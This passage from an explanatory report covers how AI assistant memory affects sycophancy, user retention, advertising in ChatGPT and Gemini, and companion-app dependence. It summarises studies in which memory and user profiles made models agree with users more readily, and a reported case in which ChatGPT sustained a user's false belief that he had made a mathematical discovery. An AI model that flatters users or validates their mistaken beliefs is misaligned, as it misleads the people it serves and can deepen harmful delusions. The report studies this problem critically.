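| With the assistant's replies included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
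| With short summaries of the conversation in place of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as the notes, so the improvement didn't come from giving the model more text. But neither of the two better methods is ready for a product. Including the assistant's replies confused who had said what, and the new note about John recorded the case for breaking up in person as the user's own view. The summaries couldn't be updated, so old and new claims would pile up and contradict each other.

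Like Mem0's notes, ChatGPT's saved memories were short and drawn mostly from what the user had typed. Dreaming could be closer to the summaries, but that depends largely on whether it also keeps what ChatGPT said.

### Whose profile, and which role?

Irrelevant chats made some of the models in Jain and colleagues' study more agreeable, so any added text might have that effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that each invite unwarranted agreement. They tailored each message to one of 953 fictional people and sent it to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person.

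A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. A long run of unrelated maths, science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so length alone did not increase agreement in this experiment. Personal conversation without any profile raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation came from a different fictional person.

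All 14 models became more agreeable with a matching profile, but the rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was weaker when other text came between the profile and the message. With 32,000 tokens of technical questions in between, the rate was only 2.42 points above the level with no added text. A stored profile may therefore have the most influence early in a chat.

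Personalisation can also change how emotionally validating a reply is, not just how much it agrees with the user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short descriptions of invented users, with details such as age, job and personality. An AI judge then compared each personalised reply with an unpersonalised one. It found the personalised reply more emotionally validating 66% of the time for personal advice and 64% for moral disputes, compared with the 50% expected if the descriptions had no effect.

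Yet when the model was giving advice, the personalised reply accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 27% of comparisons. The models were warmer, but they also used information about the user to suggest a different way of seeing the problem. Personalisation had the opposite effect in debates, where the model had to defend a position. There, the judge found the personalised reply more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time.

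In Kelley and Riedl's moral disputes, personalisation didn't change how the models assigned blame. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' results, since both teams took their cases from the same Reddit forum. But Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise their answers, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave them a description of the user without saying how to use it. Kelley and Riedl's invented users also had randomly chosen traits, which gave the models little information about how those users would want a dispute judged. Testing the same profile with and without the instruction would help show which difference matters.

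### Why the numbers differ so much

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median sycophancy failure rate of 97% across 18 models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. The test is therefore good for comparing models under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often assistants with memory flatter their users in ordinary use.

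The content of the memory explains much of the remaining variation. A stored belief about the exact question influences the answer more directly than a general profile does, which is one reason Mem0's effect on moral questions was so much larger than the average in Meta's study. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found a large effect when a factual question followed a user's mistaken memory, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. In the worst case, the sycophancy rate of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. Scoring also matters, since a study that checks whether a reply contains any criticism will get different results from one that checks whether the final answer changed.

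None of these experiments measured the memory people use in ChatGPT or Gemini. Jain and colleagues say they couldn't, because the companies don't offer those features through their programming interfaces. Researchers instead built profiles themselves or used other companies' memory systems. The effect of memory on sycophancy could be smaller in ChatGPT and Gemini, since OpenAI and Google may filter memories more carefully and many real memories are about things like diet or coding style, which seldom bear on whether the user is right. It could also be larger, since two weeks of chats is very little next to the years of history a ChatGPT user may have. The experiments establish that memory can make sycophancy worse in most of the models tested, but not how large the effect is in these two products.

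### What better design could avoid

Developers could prevent memory from causing flattery by removing it, but users would lose its benefits too. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found that removing all memory sharply reduced sycophancy but also made the models much less accurate. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same trade-off when they gave models only the memories that closely matched the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. An assistant with that setting would probably suggest meat dishes to a user who had already said they were vegetarian.

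More selective filters keep more of the benefit. The one in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* lowered sycophancy on factual questions in every model tested, with a smaller loss of accuracy. But filtering by relevance can let through a user's false beliefs, because a false belief about vaccines is highly relevant to the user's next question about vaccines. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model choose which memories to pass on, unrelated memories intruded less often, but sycophancy hardly changed.

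*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The researchers had models consider whether they needed the user's profile before answering. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal details from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 42.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 34.0% for resisting sycophancy, compared with 99.8% without personalisation. A company that fixes over-personalisation, the problem OP-Bench measured, can't assume it has also fixed sycophancy.

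Controlling what the model does with a belief after retrieving it seems more promising. The best-balanced instructions in PersistBench told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. *Memadapter* (2026) compares several other approaches, including grouping memories by subject and training a separate filter to admit or reject each memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. Bensal and colleagues would change the stored record to keep both the user's claim and the assistant's objection without confusing the two.

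Much of the sycophancy that memory adds therefore looks avoidable. Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed when it got a matching profile, and the conversation summaries cut Mem0's sycophancy rate by about two-thirds with no loss of recall. But companies would have to look for the problem. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A useful test for memory would ask ChatGPT the same questions with memory on and off, and OpenAI could publish the difference. Users can already try a rough version by asking about a quarrel or a business plan a second time in an unpersonalised temporary chat.

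## Does memory keep users by being useful or by making them dependent?

An assistant that flatters people may keep them for longer, which gives its maker a reason not to look hard for flattery. Critics who see memory as a way to capture attention build on this suspicion. They argue that memory makes an assistant harder to replace, because a rival starts out knowing nothing about the user. They also argue that companies profit from continued use, and that people return to products that affirm them and seem to know them, so companies will tune memory to bring people back, whether or not this is good for users.

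People return to a good doctor partly because the doctor knows their history, so they don't have to explain the bad knee again, and partly because changing practices would be a nuisance. The practice also earns money from their visits. We would expect people to keep using an assistant that remembers them whether it is useful or makes them dependent, so we can't tell which from figures on repeat use. It is more useful to look at why people stay and how the company makes money when they do.

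### What users would leave behind

Altman expects memory to help OpenAI keep its users. In *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*, Kantrowitz (2025) reports that Altman believes people will get to know an AI, invest in it and then keep using it. Kantrowitz calls memory a potential "moat", meaning an advantage that competitors find hard to overcome.

Two months earlier, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said that most people would want one AI service that was useful across their whole life. He said they would sign in to other companies' services with their OpenAI account and want the AI to "still know you" there. If that happens, a person who leaves ChatGPT could also lose personalisation in other apps. But Altman did not expect one company to take the whole market.

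Users can take some of this information elsewhere. The participants in Karnam and colleagues' study handed over copies of their conversations, and anyone can paste ChatGPT's memory summary into another assistant. Google's Gemini privacy notice (2026) has a section on data imported from other AI platforms. A pasted summary would probably include a vegetarian diet or a list of diving equipment. But ChatGPT's summary leaves things out, and ChatGPT can look up old chats and files that the new assistant doesn't have.

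Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, describes the profiles that AI companies build as "accumulated, private, and usually non-portable". He wants open standards for moving them and full user control, so that companies have to compete for people who can easily leave. He also doubts that the companies will look after the profiles well, since they have enormous valuations to justify. A standard format would make it easier to leave but would not protect the profiles, because each company a user tried would end up with a copy.

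Connected accounts don't always tie people to one assistant. Gmail works with Gemini and, on some plans, with ChatGPT, so a user who switches between them may only have to give permission again. Tasks are harder to move. Google says that when Gemini carries out a task, it may use the user's saved schedules and a remote browser with the cookies that keep them signed in to websites. A user who had given Gemini a dozen such tasks would have to set them all up again with another assistant.

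Memory makes an assistant harder to leave, largely because it is useful. Users wouldn't miss a profile that had never improved an answer. How a company treats users who want to leave is a better sign of its intentions than whether memory makes leaving harder. If OpenAI offered a complete export that other assistants could read, users could leave ChatGPT more easily, and it would remain just as helpful to those who stayed.

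### Ads chosen with the help of memory

A subscription gives a company a reason to keep people subscribed, but not necessarily to keep them talking, since every reply costs money to produce. Advertising does give it a reason to keep them talking, because more conversation leaves room for more ads.

OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February 2026, and by August it had launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The labelled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans don't get them.

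ChatGPT can use memory to help choose ads. OpenAI says it matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* adds that if a user has both memory and ad personalisation turned on, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select an ad. OpenAI gives the example of someone researching recipes who sees an ad for a meal kit. If ChatGPT remembered that they were vegetarian, it could presumably pick a vegetarian kit.

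Users have a fair amount of control over whether memory shapes the ads they see. A separate switch keeps past chats and memory out of ad selection, so a person can let ChatGPT remember their diet for recipes but not for advertising. Ads then depend mainly on the current chat. At first, OpenAI did not offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, ChatGPT asks people to opt in before ads draw on their earlier activity. OpenAI's help page mentions only a setting that users can turn off, so the default may vary by region.

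OpenAI also gives advertisers only total views and clicks, not chats or memories, and says they can't influence ChatGPT's answers. It doesn't show ads in temporary chats or alongside conversations about health, mental health or politics. Free users can opt out of ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose access to tools such as image generation.

A company can choose more relevant ads without making anybody talk for longer, so none of this is engagement capture by itself. But advertising gives OpenAI a second reason to remember things about people, and it makes a free user who returns every day worth more than one who gets a good answer and leaves.

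### Does OpenAI tune memory to bring people back?

OpenAI's advertising principles include the statement "We don't optimize for time spent", and the company says it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. If OpenAI keeps to this, it rules out one well-known way of capturing attention, but the company could still tune memory to increase the share of users who come back the next week, even while making each conversation shorter. Measuring that share is reasonable because people stop using products that don't help them, so a company that ignored it would miss useful feedback.

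OpenAI's published tests of its 2026 memory system don't measure retention. They are some evidence for user-centred design, but they don't show what else the company measures. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its ad test had no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and that people dismissed few ads. It gave no figures and didn't explain how it measured trust.

Altman argues that OpenAI's commercial interest protects users. Asked in the Stratechery interview whether ChatGPT's results would favour shops that let people pay inside it, he replied that trust in ChatGPT would "fall precipitously" if OpenAI ever stopped trying to give people the best answer. This is a reasonable argument about shopping, where a buyer can discover that a recommended mattress was overpriced. It works less well for flattery, because someone told they were right in a quarrel may never find out that the answer was bad.

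### Google's new exception for connected data

Google has used search queries to sell advertising for decades. But in its Gemini privacy notice, updated on 26 October 2026, it says that it does not use people's Gemini chats to show them ads, and that it will tell them clearly if this changes.

Ten days earlier, Google had relaxed a related rule. Its general privacy policy used to say that it didn't show people personalised ads based on their content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The new version adds an exception for people who make this data available to other Google services that support personalised ads (Ghedin, 2026, *Blink and you missed it*). Google gives Personal Intelligence as an example of such a choice.

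The change mainly affects Google Search, including AI Mode. If someone connected Gmail so that Search could recommend restaurants near a hotel they had booked, Search may now also use details of that booking to show them ads. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) looks at how Google reconciles this with its assurance that ads are not based "directly" on anyone's inbox. According to Google's help page, Search may use "summaries, excerpts and inferences" drawn from emails and photos to personalise results, and may use the same information for ads. Google says it doesn't target ads by sensitive categories such as health or religion.

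Google accurately calls the connection entirely opt-in, but many people connected their apps to get better answers, months before the exception for advertising existed. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, notes that people who are happy for Google to use their data to answer questions might not want it to use that data to choose ads. Users can disconnect their apps, but Google may keep information already saved in their Search history.

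Google also seems to want ads in Gemini itself. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to develop them. The listing describes using context from several messages in a chat to match people with relevant ads. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) attributes the plan to slowing growth in Google's advertising business. The listing shows that Google intends to develop these ads, but it may not release them, and using several messages from one chat is a smaller step than using a memory of past chats. As of early December 2026, memory helped to choose ads in ChatGPT but, according to Google, not in the Gemini app.

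### Why people come back

Experiments support the claim that people go back to what affirms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared people's reactions to flattering and less flattering AI answers about personal conflicts. An earlier preprint reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. Flattery made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

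The researchers varied how much the model agreed with people, not what it remembered about them. The "dependence" in their title is also based largely on people's stated willingness to return, which is weaker than reliance they find hard to reduce. Still, memory made most of the models in the sycophancy studies more agreeable, and people are more willing to return to agreeable models. Memory could well increase repeat use this way, although that conclusion combines results from separate experiments.

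Companion apps offer a more direct view of attachment, because people use them for the relationship. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 American users of two popular companion apps, Replika and Character.ai. Its questions on dependence, such as whether people could see themselves becoming restless if they had to stop using their companion, came from a scale for Facebook addiction. People who engaged more with their companion tended to be more attached to it and more dependent on it, but a survey like this can't show which came first.

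The researchers then built a plain chatbot from GPT-4.1 and a few lines of instructions, and paid 110 of the same people to talk to it once a week for four weeks. Eighty-four completed all four. From the second week, the chatbot retrieved each person's earlier sessions before replying. At first, people rated it quite differently from their own companions, but the ratings began to converge from the third week.

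The study can't show that the chatbot's memory caused this, because every participant had the version with memory. People might also have warmed to a chatbot without memory, simply by talking to it every week. Some of the people who liked the chatbot least may have dropped out, which would have made the remaining ratings more favourable overall. The study's closest measure of memory is its set of questions about agency, which cover a companion's apparent capacity to plan, think and remember, among other things. People who saw more agency in their companion felt a stronger social connection with it, but the analysis doesn't separate memory from the other capacities.

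The same result raises a problem for the lock-in argument. If, after three weekly conversations, people begin to see a generic chatbot much as they see their own companion, a companion may be easier to replace than that argument implies. But the participants still had their old companions, so the study doesn't show how they would have felt about losing them.

A better test of memory would randomly give half the participants an assistant that remembers them and the other half the same assistant without memory. Everyone would use it as much as they liked for a few months, and the researchers would then measure loneliness, reliance on its advice and how hard people found it to stop. Hwang and colleagues paid participants each week to return, so their study can't show whether people would have returned anyway.

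### When the conversation feeds a delusion

The most serious reports about memory concern people who develop delusions while talking to a chatbot. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reconstructed one case from the full transcript. Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks and became convinced that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He stopped believing this after he described the discovery to Gemini, which had not been part of the earlier conversation and replied that his claim was almost certainly false.

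The reporters also had Claude and Gemini continue the conversation from parts of the transcript, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. The difference between Gemini's two answers suggests that the accumulated text did a lot to sustain the delusion. Memory across chats can bring text like this into a conversation that the user thinks is new, but a single very long chat can have the same effect without a memory feature. The case is a reason to study memory's role in delusions, but it doesn't show how often memory contributes to them.

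### How close should an assistant get?

Altman told Kantrowitz in December 2025 that he was surprised by how many people wanted a bond with a chatbot. He thought users wanted chatbots to know them and to be warm and supportive. By Kantrowitz's account, he planned to give users plenty of freedom to decide how close they got to ChatGPT. He also said ChatGPT would not pressure people into exclusive relationships with it, but he was convinced some competitors' products would.

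A promise not to press users into exclusivity is meaningful, and outsiders could notice if a company broke it, for example if its chatbot discouraged people from seeing their friends. A promise to let users choose how close they get is harder to assess. Someone lonely in January might choose a closeness they would regret by June, and an assistant that remembered everything they said in between would be harder to step back from. Kantrowitz found it unnerving to think about where the incentives lead when the emotional bond is the product.

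Closeness can also help people. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested PAIR, a companion that remembers a person's recurring worries, their corrections and which advice worked. Nineteen people used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions, or about four a day each. They reported feeling better after guided conversations, and rated these conversations as more helpful as the two weeks went on. They said the support felt personal partly because PAIR remembered past experiences, and complained when it forgot a correction or repeated its advice.

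Helpfulness ratings rose while the number of sessions showed no reliable trend. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for if an assistant became more helpful without making people need it more often. But two weeks is a short time to become dependent, and all 19 people used a companion with memory, so the ratings may have risen because people got better at using it. Quan and colleagues also cite a review of 32 randomised trials, which found that AI support eased symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant effect in the long term. More personalised support tended to have larger effects.

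How an assistant uses a memory may matter as much as whether it has one. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. Some valued being remembered, and one said that when a character remembered something unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person." Others described memories that came up at the wrong moment. One woman's companion asked whether she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been feeling low two days earlier. Another user asked for an iced drink and got a reminder not to have anything cold.

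Mistakes like these annoy people, so a company has good commercial reasons to fix them. The user who felt that the character was a real person is a harder case. She enjoyed the effect, and a company could strengthen it either to please her or to keep her using the product.

Guo and colleagues propose a fix called Reconsider, a set of instructions that makes the model check, before using a memory, whether it is still true, whether the user would permit its use and whether it would add anything at that moment. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it or ask the user first. In 400 comparisons across five models, two AI judges preferred the replies written with Reconsider by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, although the improvement was not statistically clear for the GPT and Claude models. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who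 use AI companions also prefer these replies.
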